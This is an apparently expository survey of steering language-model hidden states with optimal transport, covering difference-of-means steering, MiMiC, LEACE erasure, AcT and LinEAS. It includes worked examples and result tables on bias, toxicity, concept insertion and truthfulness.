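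Suppose half of the source mass lies at 0 and half at 1, and the target has equal halves at 2 and 3. Moving both halves by 2 gives an average squared distance of 4. Sending 0 to 3 and 1 to 2 produces the same final distribution, but the average squared distance is 5 because squaring gives more weight to the longer move. A more general version of the problem allows the mass at one point to split among several destinations.

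Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, describe optimal transport as a way to define the least disruptive alignment of two sets of hidden states. This is appealing for steering because a hidden state encodes much besides the attribute being steered, and a short move should disturb less of that other information than a long one.

### The map between two Gaussians

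For most pairs of distributions, the optimal map has no formula. Gaussian distributions, the bell curve and its counterparts in higher dimensions, are an exception because their mean and covariance matrix describe them completely. The covariance matrix has the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and the covariances between coordinates elsewhere.

In one dimension, let the source have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the target mean 3 and standard deviation 2. The optimal map is

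$$T(x)=3+\tfrac{2}{1}(x-0)=3+2x.$$

The affine map sends −1 to 1, so a point one standard deviation below the source mean lands one standard deviation below the target mean. The mean shift sends −1 to 2, because it matches the target mean but leaves the standard deviation at 1. The shift moves points slightly less, with an average squared distance of 9 compared with 10 for the affine map.

With many dimensions, let $\mu_S$ and $\mu_T$ be the two means and $\Sigma_S$ and $\Sigma_T$ the two covariance matrices. The optimal map is

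$$T(h)=\mu_T+A(h-\mu_S),\qquad A=\Sigma_S^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_S^{1/2}\,\Sigma_T\,\Sigma_S^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Sigma_S^{-1/2}.$$

The square root of a covariance matrix is the symmetric matrix, with no negative eigenvalues, that gives the original when multiplied by itself. To see that $A$ produces the target covariance, write $M$ for the product inside the large brackets. Then

$$A\,\Sigma_S A=\Sigma_S^{-1/2}M^{1/2}M^{1/2}\Sigma_S^{-1/2}=\Sigma_S^{-1/2}M\,\Sigma_S^{-1/2}=\Sigma_T.$$

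Other matrices produce the target covariance too. In the one-dimensional example, $3-2x$ also has mean 3 and standard deviation 2, but it reverses the order of the points and costs 18 instead of 10. The matrix $A$ is the only positive definite solution, which means that it stretches or shrinks along perpendicular axes without flipping or rotating anything. The total cost of the optimal map is

$$\lVert\mu_T-\mu_S\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_S+\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_T-2\operatorname{tr}M^{1/2},$$

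where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In the example this is $9+1+4-4=10$.

If both sets have the same covariance $\Sigma$, then $M=\Sigma^2$, its square root is $\Sigma$, and $A=\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\Sigma\,\Sigma^{-1/2}$ is the identity matrix. The map becomes

$$T(h)=h+\mu_T-\mu_S,$$

which is the difference of means at a strength of 1. As Abdullaev and colleagues and Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, point out, steering with a difference of means is therefore already optimal transport, for two Gaussians that differ only in location.

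### Two optimal steering functions

Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, derived both maps without assuming Gaussian hidden states. They considered affine functions $s(h)=Wh+b$ applied only to source states, and looked for the one with the smallest average squared change under each of two requirements.

Their first requirement is that the steered source states have the target mean. The best function is then the difference of means. The average squared change splits into two parts:

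$$\mathbb{E}\lVert s(h)-h\rVert^2=\lVert\mu_T-\mu_S\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}\lVert (s(h)-h)-(\mu_T-\mu_S)\rVert^2.$$

The requirement fixes the first part, and the second part is zero only if every state moves by the same vector. This justified a method that Subramani, Li and their colleagues had already used because it worked.

The second requirement is that the covariances also match. The best affine function is then the Gaussian transport map, which Singh and colleagues call MiMiC, for "minimally modified counterfactuals". They remark in the proof that the constraints alone determine the solution, so minimising the change is irrelevant. This is true only among positive definite matrices, because the reversed map $3-2x$ also satisfies the constraints.

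Both functions are optimal only in the sense that they minimise distance between hidden states. The next-token distribution may be much more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others, so the shortest move doesn't necessarily disturb the text least.

### Erasing an attribute instead of moving it

The requirement of equal means comes from research on concept erasure, which removes an attribute from hidden states instead of moving them to one side of it. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that if all classes have the same mean, no linear classifier can beat one that ignores the hidden state and always gives the same answer. They also proved the converse. Equal means are sufficient because a linear classifier's average score for a class equals its score for the class mean. Classes with the same mean therefore have the same average score, and under a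 convex loss, such as cross-entropy, variation around that average can't lower the loss.

LEACE, or least-squares concept erasure, makes the means equal with the smallest average squared change that an affine function can achieve:

$$r(h)=h-W^{+}PW(h-\mu).$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of all states together, and $W=(\Sigma^{1/2})^{+}$, where the plus sign marks a pseudoinverse, which exists even when the inverse does not. Multiplying by $W$ rescales the states so that they vary equally in all directions. The projection $P$ then keeps only the part that covaries with the attribute's label. $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result from the original state.

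With two classes and an invertible $\Sigma$, the formula removes a single direction. Writing $v$ for the difference of means,

$$r(h)=h-\frac{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}\,v.$$

The vector $\Sigma^{-1}v$ points the same way as the weights of the best linear classifier in the earlier comparison of probes with differences of means. LEACE uses this direction to measure how much of the attribute a state contains, then removes it by shifting the state along the difference of means.

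An example from Belrose and colleagues shows how LEACE differs from steering. The states (1,2) and (−1,0) have the attribute, while (1,0) and (−1,−2) lack it. LEACE moves the first state of each class to (1,1) and the second to (−1,−1), so the classes become identical. Steering adds the difference of the class means, (0,2), to the states that lack the attribute. This moves (1,0) to (1,2) and (−1,−2) to (−1,0), the same positions as the states that have it.

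Making the classes identical may be the goal for gender bias, but it probably isn't for toxicity, because a model that can't distinguish toxic from harmless text may write toxic text as often as before or, as Singh and colleagues warn, more often.

Despite this guarantee, a nonlinear classifier may recover the attribute, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that even a linear score can remain informative when used to rank examples. For example, if one class has scores of −1, −1 and 2 and the other has three zeros, both classes average zero, but a score from the first class is lower than one from the second in two thirds of all pairs.

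Erasure can also make a model worse at predicting text. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, at every layer of several language models. The loss of LLaMA-7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. The loss of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model rose from 0.62 to 3.20, worse than the 2.66 of a baseline that uses only token frequencies. They conclude that the models rely heavily on part-of-speech information. Part of the damage depends on the method, though, since an older eraser that ignores correlations between entries raised LLaMA-7B's loss to 3.24.

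### Gender and dialect bias

Singh and colleagues compared LEACE with their two functions on short biographies from the web, labelled with gender and one of 28 professions. They took one last-layer hidden state per biography from each of three models and moved the men's states toward the women's. They used a small neural network, 96.8 percent accurate on held-out data, to select which states to move. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the profession.

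For each profession, they calculate the share of men and the share of women whom the classifier recognises as members, and take the difference. Their measure of bias, the gap, is the root mean square of these differences across professions.

| Model | Change | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 0.155 | 79.9% |
| BERT | LEACE | 0.137 | 79.7% |
| BERT | Means | 0.141 | 79.7% |
| BERT | Means and covariances | 0.093 | 78.5% |
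| GPT-2 | None | 0.168 | 67.6% |
| GPT-2 | LEACE | 0.093 | 67.0% |
| GPT-2 | Means | 0.094 | 67.0% |
| GPT-2 | Means and covariances | 0.070 | 66.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 0.143 | 78.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | LEACE | 0.133 | 79.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | Means | 0.139 | 79.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | Means and covariances | 0.085 | 78.3% |

Matching covariances as well as means reduces the gap by 40 to 58 percent and lowers accuracy by at most 1.6 points. LEACE and the mean shift give similar results, and neither achieves much on BERT or Llama 2.

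One reason may be that the profession classifier is trained after the change. In Belrose and colleagues' own test on BERT, the gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084 after erasure, but rose to 0.158 when they refitted the classifier on the erased states. Even when the means for men and women are equal over all biographies, the two groups can still differ within a profession, and a new classifier can use these differences.

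Covariance matching also breaks up clusters. In the original hidden states, biographies tend to lie near others of the same gender. After the affine map, about 52 percent of a biography's 128 nearest neighbours shared its gender, the rate expected by chance when 52 percent of the biographies describe men. Singh and colleagues prove a weaker result for any distribution, that the average squared distance between two steered source states equals the average squared distance between a steered source state and a target state.

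Matching the covariances made no such difference in a second experiment, where the classifier predicted whether tweets in African-American English and Standard American English were positive or negative. Increasing the share of African-American English among the positive tweets from 50 to 95 percent raised the unsteered gap from 0.064 to 0.193. After either kind of steering, the gap no longer rose steadily with this share, although it was still highest, at 0.07 to 0.09, in the most skewed data.

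But accuracy on that data fell from 90.7 to 64.7 percent with both functions, according to the full results in the appendix. The main text reports a final accuracy of 63.5 percent and describes the effect as moderate. When dialect and sentiment coincide in 95 percent of the examples, moving states from one dialect to the other also moves them from one sentiment to the other, and no affine map fitted on dialect labels alone can separate the two.

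### Toxicity in generated text

For the generation experiment, Singh and colleagues fitted both functions to toxic and non-toxic online comments, using the hidden state at each comment's last token. They applied the functions at each generation step to the hidden state in GPT-2 Large's last layer, but only if it was closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic one. The model continued 10,000 harmless openings from RealToxicityPrompts 25 times each, with up to 20 tokens per continuation.

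The first measure in the table is the Perspective classifier's score for the most toxic of each prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over prompts. The toxicity probability depends on how often a score exceeds 0.5. The perplexity of the generated text is computed with GPT2-XL, and the last column is the steered model's own perplexity on Wikipedia articles.

| Change | Applied to | Maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity of output | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
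|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.39 | 0.25 | 24.7 | 22.6 |
| Means | States near toxic mean | 0.33 | 0.16 | 28.0 | 22.7 |
| Means and covariances | States near toxic mean | 0.29 | 0.09 | 30.7 | 24.2 |
| Means | All states | 0.28 | 0.11 | 32.4 | 23.7 |
| Means and covariances | All states | 0.17 | 0.03 | 36.4 | 54.0 |

When both act on the same states, the affine map reduces toxicity more than the shift does, but it also makes the output less predictable. In one published sample, the steered text gets stuck repeating "science science science". In the middle rows of the table, adding the plain difference of means to every state gives almost the same toxicity and perplexity as the selective affine map, which further weakens the case for matching covariances. The experiment also kept the shift at a strength of 1, and a stronger shift might have closed the rest of the gap.

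Applying the affine map to every state gives the lowest toxicity but more than doubles perplexity on Wikipedia. The one-dimensional example suggests why. The map $3+2x$ takes source states with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 to the target mean of 3 and standard deviation of 2. Applied to states already in the target set, it produces a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 4, far from either set. The shift moves the same states to a mean of 6 and doesn't change their standard deviation. It is therefore much more important with an affine map than with a shift to identify which states need changing.

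Both functions do better than Plug and Play Language Models, which reached a maximum toxicity of 0.38 and a perplexity of 32.6 despite computing gradients at every token. The affine map performs about as well as further training GPT-2 on non-toxic text (0.27 and 30.3). It does much worse than DExperts, which adjusts the output probabilities with additional models trained on toxic and non-toxic text (0.21 and 27.2). Singh and colleagues copied the figures for these three methods from an earlier paper. They suspect their own results are worse because they fitted the functions on the last tokens of finished comments but applied them in the middle of unfinished ones.

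### Hidden states are only roughly Gaussian

The map matches the means and covariances whatever the shapes of the two distributions. The stronger claim, that it carries the whole source distribution onto the target, relies on the Gaussian assumption. The textbook *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) extends this claim to pairs of distributions obtained by stretching and shifting the same spherically symmetric distribution. Outside such families, the mapped source and the target can still differ in everything except mean and covariance.

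Hidden states are closer to Gaussian in some parts of a model than in others. *Expected Attention* (2025) finds that hidden states at the input to each layer's feed-forward part are mostly single-peaked and close to Gaussian, with a few extreme outliers. The outliers can be very large. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports an excess kurtosis of 81 for one dimension of a model with 160 million parameters. Excess kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are and is zero for a Gaussian.

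Outliers matter because the covariance squares them. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) finds values of about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with at most 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In models with such large values in the middle layers, one or two directions account for 50 to 90 percent of those layers' variance. The last layer, where Singh and colleagues steered GPT-2, has dimensions that are extreme for most inputs. According to *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025), these dimensions help models predict frequent words, so rescaling them could change how often the model picks common words, even though this is unrelated to toxicity.

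Hidden states may also form several clusters, for instance one for insults and another for threats. *Continuum-marginal optimal transport* (2026), a paper on numerical methods, explains that an affine map generally can't carry one two-peaked distribution onto another, because shrinking the distance between the peaks also shrinks the width of each peak. Abdullaev and colleagues address this problem with maps between clusters.

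*Measuring Optimal Transport in Transformer Depth* (2026) provides indirect evidence, since it compares layers rather than attributes. The Gaussian map explains only 39 percent of how hidden states move as they leave Pythia-160m. Most of this movement is a rearrangement that cannot be reproduced by shifting and stretching the whole set of states.

### A covariance matrix needs many examples

A mean has one number per entry, but a covariance matrix has one for every pair of entries. *AEGIS* (2026), a paper on robot-control models, notes that this comes to about 2.1 million numbers for 2,048 entries. A sample of $n$ states varies in at most $n-1$ directions, so the 290 pairs that were enough for a corrigibility vector in Contrastive Activation Addition would leave thousands of directions in Llama 2 with no measured variance. In that case $\Sigma_S^{-1/2}$ doesn't exist, because no finite scaling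 turns zero variance into the variance of the target.

Even with enough examples to invert the covariance matrix, the estimated map can be poor. In one dimension, the map multiplies each deviation from the mean by the ratio of the target's standard deviation to the source's. If both are 0.1 but the source's is estimated as 0.05 from a small sample, the map doubles every deviation when it should leave them unchanged. Directions with little variance are affected most, because small absolute errors there cause large errors in the ratio.

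The simplest remedy is to collect more data. LEACE needs a covariance matrix too, and Belrose and colleagues used about four million tokens to fit their erasers for language models. Another remedy is to reduce the number of dimensions first, as Singh and colleagues did in the biography experiment when they compressed Llama 2's hidden states to 768 entries.

*Adapting Without Gradients* (2026), which adapts classifiers to new data, adds a small constant to every variance before inverting the covariance matrix, so that no direction has zero estimated variance. With fewer than two examples per dimension, it drops the covariances and keeps only the variances. Each coordinate then gets its own shift and stretch, which a few hundred examples are enough to estimate, but this doesn't correct correlations between coordinates.

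## Transporting each coordinate separately

*Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues at Apple, 2025) introduces a steering method called Activation Transport, or AcT. It treats each coordinate of a hidden state as a separate transport problem, with its own shift and stretch.

### Sorting solves the one-dimensional problem

In one dimension, the cheapest way to move a set of points onto an equally large target set is to sort both and pair them in order, the smallest with the smallest and the largest with the largest. To see why, take two source values $a<a'$ and two target values $b<b'$. Crossing the pairs costs at least as much as keeping them in order:

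$$\big[(a-b')^2+(a'-b)^2\big]-\big[(a-b)^2+(a'-b')^2\big]=2(a'-a)(b'-b)\ge 0.$$

Uncrossing two pairs therefore never raises the transport cost, and repeating this until no pairs cross matches the values in sorted order. For continuous distributions, the same rule matches percentiles, so a value at the 30th percentile of the source moves to the 30th percentile of the target. Hidden states with thousands of coordinates have no natural order, so finding their best pairing is much harder.

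### A slope and an intercept for each coordinate

The exact one-dimensional map would require storing the ranked values of both sets for every coordinate, and with few examples it would reproduce every accident of the sample. Rodríguez and colleagues fit a straight line to the sorted pairs instead. If $a_{(1)}\le\dots\le a_{(n)}$ are the sorted source values of one coordinate, $b_{(1)}\le\dots\le b_{(n)}$ the sorted target values, and $m_a$ and $m_b$ the two means, the map is

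$$T(a)=\omega a+\beta,\qquad \omega=\frac{\sum_i (a_{(i)}-m_a)(b_{(i)}-m_b)}{\sum_i (a_{(i)}-m_a)^2},\qquad \beta=m_b-\omega m_a.$$

This method, called Linear-AcT, is ordinary least-squares regression on the sorted pairs. In the simplest form, Mean-AcT, the slope $\omega$ is fixed at 1, so the map only adds the difference of means.

Suppose a coordinate has source values −1, 0, 1 and 4, with mean 1, and target values 2, 3, 3 and 8, with mean 4. The deviations from the means are −2, −1, 0, 3 and −2, −1, −1, 4, so

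$$\omega=\frac{4+1+0+12}{4+1+0+9}=\frac{17}{14}\approx 1.21,\qquad \beta=4-\frac{17}{14}\approx 2.79.$$

| Source value | Paired target | Linear-AcT | Mean-AcT |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 1.57 | 2 |
| 0 | 3 | 2.79 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 4.00 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 7.64 | 7 |

The squared errors add up to 1.36 for Linear-AcT and 2 for Mean-AcT. A preprint with the same title (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) has a different formula for the slope, with the squared target deviations in the denominator. That formula would give a slope of 17/22 and shrink a spread that the map should widen.

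The Gaussian transport map for a single coordinate has a slightly steeper slope than Linear-AcT. Its slope is the ratio of the two standard deviations, which is 1.25 here. Linear-AcT's slope is this ratio times the correlation between the two sorted lists, which is 0.97 here, so its mapped values can have less spread than the target but never more.

The maps take up little memory because they store only a slope and an intercept for each coordinate. For Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, maps at 52 points in the network need 0.91 megabytes, while full matrices at the same points would need about 1.1 gigabytes. If the steering strength is fixed, a developer can merge the slopes and intercepts into the weights of the preceding linear operation, so steering adds no time to generation.

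### Fitting the maps inside a network

The fit needs one value per text, so AcT averages each coordinate over all the tokens, whereas many earlier methods use only the last token. In a toxicity test on Gemma 2, 0.70 percent of the model's continuations were toxic with averaging, compared with 0.47 percent with the last token. But the last-token maps lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 53.1 to 48.5 percent, while the averaged maps lowered it only to 51.9. Averaging also creates a mismatch, because during generation the maps act on single tokens, whose values vary more than the averages used in the fit.

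The maps at different layers also affect each other. If a change at one layer carries half of the intended shift into the next, a map fitted there on unsteered texts would add the full shift on top of that half. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore fit the layers in order. They fit the first map, run the texts through the model with that map applied, use the resulting values to fit the second, and so on. The benefit in their tests was small. With Linear-AcT on Gemma 2, 0.65 percent of continuations were toxic when they fitted all layers at once and 0.56 percent when they fitted them in order, a difference well within the variation between runs.

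The fitted line is an extrapolation for values beyond those in the examples. When removing an attribute, AcT leaves any value outside the range of the source examples unchanged. In the worked example this range is −1 to 4, so a value of 6 stays at 6 instead of moving to about 10. This limit makes the map discontinuous, since 4 moves to 7.64 while 4.1 stays at 4.1. The limit still helped on Gemma 2, where Linear-AcT raised perplexity on Wikipedia more without it. When adding an attribute, AcT applies the maps to all values.

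The last ingredient is the steering strength $\alpha$, which moves each value only part of the way:

$$T_\alpha(a)=(1-\alpha)\,a+\alpha\,T(a),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

At a strength of 0 nothing changes, and at 1 the value moves the full distance. At 0.5, the 4 in the example becomes 5.82. Rodríguez and colleagues contrast this range with earlier methods, whose strengths have no upper limit and have to be tuned for each model and task. For Mean-AcT, however, the formula reduces to $a+\alpha(m_b-m_a)$, which is the same as adding a difference of means. The formula also allows strengths above 1. The limit is a recommendation based on the idea that full transport should be enough, which experiments can test.

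### Toxicity experiments with AcT

Rodríguez and colleagues had Gemma 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 continue 1,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts. A classifier and an instruction-tuned Llama 3 both judged the continuations. The researchers also measured the steered model's MMLU score, its perplexity on 20,000 Wikipedia sentences, and the perplexity of its output under Mistral-7B.

They compared AcT with Activation Addition, with Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) using the probe direction, and with AurA, which dampens individual coordinates according to how well they separate toxic from harmless text. For each method, the table shows the best type of layer and, where the strength is adjustable, the strength that reduced toxicity most while raising Wikipedia perplexity by less than one point.

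| Model | Method | Toxic (classifier) | Toxic (Llama 3) | Perplexity on Wikipedia | Perplexity of output | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 4.17% | 13.4% | 13.98 | 6.68 | 53.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Activation Addition | 3.96% | 13.4% | 14.69 | 6.67 | 53.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | AurA | 2.12% | 9.0% | 14.18 | 7.04 | 53.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | ITI | 0.74% | 5.4% | 14.90 | 7.44 | 52.6% |
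| Gemma 2 2B | Mean-AcT | 0.54% | 4.1% | 14.21 | 7.59 | 51.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Linear-AcT | 0.56% | 4.1% | 14.79 | 7.99 | 51.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 5.80% | 15.0% | 9.06 | 5.68 | 65.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | Activation Addition | 5.57% | 15.7% | 9.71 | 5.85 | 65.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | AurA | 1.90% | 8.1% | 9.52 | 6.05 | 65.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | ITI | 1.60% | 6.5% | 9.48 | 6.17 | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | Mean-AcT | 1.38% | 5.6% | 9.56 | 6.36 | 64.7% |
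| Llama 3 8B | Linear-AcT | 1.35% | 6.7% | 9.56 | 6.28 | 64.5% |

The slope doesn't help reduce toxicity here. Mean-AcT removes as much as Linear-AcT on both models and disturbs Gemma 2 slightly less, even though the activations of toxic and harmless sentences have different standard deviations in that model. Makarov asks a similar question about maps between clusters, which is how much of their effect a difference of means would produce. Linear-AcT does better on diversity. On Gemma 2, its continuations score 0.134 for overlap with each other, compared with 0.140 for Mean-AcT and 0.130 without steering. In later tests, however, Linear-AcT produced repetitive text.

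AcT's advantage over ITI is modest, and on Gemma 2 it comes with a lower MMLU score. The ITI baseline is also weaker than it could be, since Li and colleagues got much better results from ITI with a difference of means. AcT's clearer advantage is that it is easier to tune. It gave its best results at a strength of 1 on both models, while ITI needed 8 on one and 3 on the other.

### Concepts and truthfulness

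To make Gemma 2 write about a given concept, Rodríguez and colleagues collected 700 sentences for each of seven concepts, such as "football", "cloud" and "church", and 700 sentences about other things. They generated 500 sentences at each steering strength and asked the instruction-tuned Llama 3 whether the concept was present. With Linear-AcT, the concept appeared most often at a strength of about 1, with a median of 87 percent across concepts and a perplexity of 8.5. Higher strengths quickly made both measures worse. Raising the strength from 0.5 to 1 can make the concept more central to the text. In one football example that begins "Once upon a time", the text at 0.5 is about a woman named Sarah who plays soccer on Saturdays, while the text at 1 is about the history of the sport.

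Mean-AcT needed a strength of about 2.5 to reach its peak, well beyond full transport, and ITI needed about 5 to match Linear-AcT. So the slope matters more for adding a concept than for removing toxicity. Both AcT maps bring the average of the source texts to the target mean at a strength of 1, so the difference must come from how they map individual values. A slope above 1 enlarges the deviations of single tokens, which may make the concept appear.

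The researchers measured truthfulness with the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, which has two scores. The first is the share of questions on which the model gives the correct answer the highest probability, and the second is the share of probability it gives to all true answers together. The researchers set the strength of the other methods so that the MMLU scores were comparable.

| Model | Method | Correct answer first | Probability of true answers | MMLU |
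|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 21.1% | 32.8% | 53.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | ITI | 24.5% | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Mean-AcT | 25.1% | 38.7% | 51.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Linear-AcT | 26.0% | 40.2% | 51.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 25.5% | 40.3% | 65.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | ITI | 30.1% | 45.4% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | Mean-AcT | 32.9% | 48.2% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | Linear-AcT | 33.2% | 48.7% | 64.8% |

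Most of the improvement again comes from the shift. The slope adds about one point to the first score on Gemma 2. On Llama 3 it adds 0.3 points, which is less than the variation between runs. Activation Addition and AurA gained at most two points.

The same maps work on image generators. With the model SDXL, full transport raised the share of images in a requested style from about 12 to 95 percent and kept about 80 percent of the similarity to the original prompt.

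### LinEAS: fitting all layers together

Fitting layer by layer takes earlier changes into account but not later ones. A map at layer 3 may match its own targets well and still cause a mismatch at layer 20. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, fit the slopes and intercepts of all layers together. Their method, LinEAS, minimises one total:

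$$\mathcal C=\sum_{\ell}\sum_{j}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\xi^{\ell}_{j,(i)}-\eta^{\ell}_{j,(i)}\big)^2.$$

Here $\xi^{\ell}_{j,(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest value of coordinate $j$ at layer $\ell$ when the model processes the source texts with all maps in place. The corresponding $\eta$ comes from running the target texts through the unmodified model. For a single coordinate at a single layer, Linear-AcT already minimizes the sum over lines with a positive slope. LinEAS differs only because changing one layer alters the values at every later layer. No formula gives the best maps for all layers jointly, so LinEAS fits them by gradient descent through the whole model, with the model's weights fixed. After training, only the slopes and intercepts are kept, and generation needs no backward pass.

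The researchers used only 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. Fitting took 564 seconds for LinEAS, compared with 16 for Linear-AcT and 4 for ITI. As a demanding comparison, they also fine-tuned each model by reinforcement learning for 5,940 seconds. The reward came from the same classifier that later scored toxicity. The second toxicity test in the table, TET, has 2,546 prompts designed to be harder.

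| Model | Method | Toxic, RealToxicityPrompts | Toxic, TET | Perplexity on Wikipedia | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | None | 3.00% | 23.1% | 13.7 | 61.0% |
| Qwen 1.5B | Difference of means, all layers | 1.15% | 5.8% | 19.3 | 37.7% |
| Qwen 1.5B | ITI | 1.87% | 18.2% | 12.4 | 60.9% |
| Qwen 1.5B | Linear-AcT | 1.50% | 13.9% | 13.9 | 60.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | LinEAS | 1.07% | 12.7% | 14.1 | 60.0% |
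| Qwen 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 1.07% | 7.9% | 13.7 | 60.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 4.00% | 13.4% | 14.8 | 53.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Difference of means, all layers | 0.80% | 2.4% | 23.5 | 26.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | ITI | 1.17% | 7.2% | 14.0 | 52.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Linear-AcT | 1.60% | 7.8% | 14.8 | 52.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | LinEAS | 0.73% | 4.0% | 15.5 | 52.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Reinforcement learning | 0.83% | 3.5% | 15.4 | 52.6% |

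LinEAS leaves Gemma 2 with roughly half the toxicity that Linear-AcT does, but slightly higher perplexity. Part of the difference in toxicity may come from where the maps act, since each method used its best type of layer, and in Gemma 2 this gave LinEAS twice as many coordinates to change. The gain is smaller on Qwen, and the two methods were about equal on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. LinEAS matches reinforcement learning on the ordinary prompts but not on the harder ones.

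Adding the plain difference of means at every layer with a strength of 1 lowered Gemma 2's MMLU score to close to 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. Adding it only at the middle layer barely changed toxicity. These runs added the vectors to the residual stream, which carries each layer's shift to the next, whereas AcT and LinEAS changed the output of parts of a layer.

Joint fitting can also select which coordinates to change. Rodríguez and colleagues add a penalty that pulls slopes toward 1 and intercepts toward 0, so that most coordinates stay unchanged. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, restricting the change to about 1 percent of the coordinates preserved the reduction in toxicity, while perplexity and MMLU improved. Running the optimisation for 10,000 steps instead of 1,000 gradually damaged the model.

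LinEAS differed most from Linear-AcT when two maps were combined, for example one for elephants and one for football. Each map was fitted separately on 50 sentences about its concept and 50 general ones. With a single map, Linear-AcT put the concept into 82 percent of Gemma 2's sentences and LinEAS into 73 percent. With two maps applied in turn, both concepts appeared in 1.3 percent of sentences for Linear-AcT and 19 percent for LinEAS with the penalty. Asking for both concepts in the prompt gave 17 percent.

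Linear-AcT probably failed because the second map was fitted on general text but receives values that the first map has already moved. Applying the map from the worked example twice takes 4 to 7.64 and then to 12.07, far beyond any target value. Smaller changes to fewer coordinates reduce this problem, but 19 percent is still low for a method meant to combine attributes.

### Giving some examples more weight

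AcT and LinEAS weight every example equally, although a sentence may mention a flower only in passing. *Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) gives more weight to examples that express the attribute more strongly. It measures that strength with influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if one text had more weight in its training.

They first write prompts with two possible endings, one with the concept and one without, such as a giraffe and a cloud. The gradient of the difference in log-probability between the endings shows which changes to the weights would favour the concept. Averaging these gradients over many prompts, each scaled to length 1, gives a direction $q$. The score of an example text $z$ is then

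$$I(z)=-\,q^\top (G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z),$$

where $\nabla_\theta L(z)$ is the gradient of the model's prediction loss on that text. The matrix $G$ describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to each change in its weights, and $\lambda$ keeps it invertible. Dividing by $G$ favours examples that would strengthen the concept without disturbing much else. Dixon and colleagues calculate a score for each layer and turn the scores into weights that sum to 1, so an example can count heavily at one layer and hardly at another.

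Weights require a more general pairing. Each source value gets an equal slice of the interval from 0 to 1, each target value gets a slice as wide as its weight, and values are paired wherever their slices overlap. If the target value 8 in the worked example counts twice as much as the others, the target mean rises from 4 to 4.8, and the fitted line has a slope of 1.19 and an intercept of 3.61. To remove an attribute, the method weights the source examples instead. It uses gradients only during fitting.

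The next table shows results for the same seven concepts and for toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, both judged by a language model. Each task has its own maps, so MMLU and perplexity on Wikipedia text appear twice.

| Model | Map | Concept present | Perplexity | MMLU | Toxic | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 1.8% | 32.3 | 54.9% | 10.7% | 32.3 | 55.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Linear-AcT | 70.8% | 91.2 | 46.6% | 1.6% | 32.4 | 52.4% |
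| Gemma 2 2B | Linear-AcT, weighted | 72.1% | 1,010 | 26.7% | 1.6% | 51.6 | 43.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | LinEAS | 54.4% | 55.4 | 49.9% | 4.1% | 32.4 | 52.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | LinEAS, weighted | 58.4% | 61.6 | 48.9% | 3.4% | 34.6 | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 3.5% | 24.2 | 55.7% | 12.3% | 24.2 | 56.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Linear-AcT | 25.1% | 38.6 | 43.1% | 7.1% | 26.1 | 51.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Linear-AcT, weighted | 2.9% | 185,000 | 28.9% | 6.4% | 34.7 | 27.6% |
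| Llama 3.2 3B | LinEAS | 28.7% | 44.9 | 49.7% | 4.7% | 25.5 | 55.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | LinEAS, weighted | 42.0% | 149.8 | 41.0% | 3.9% | 25.1 | 55.4% |

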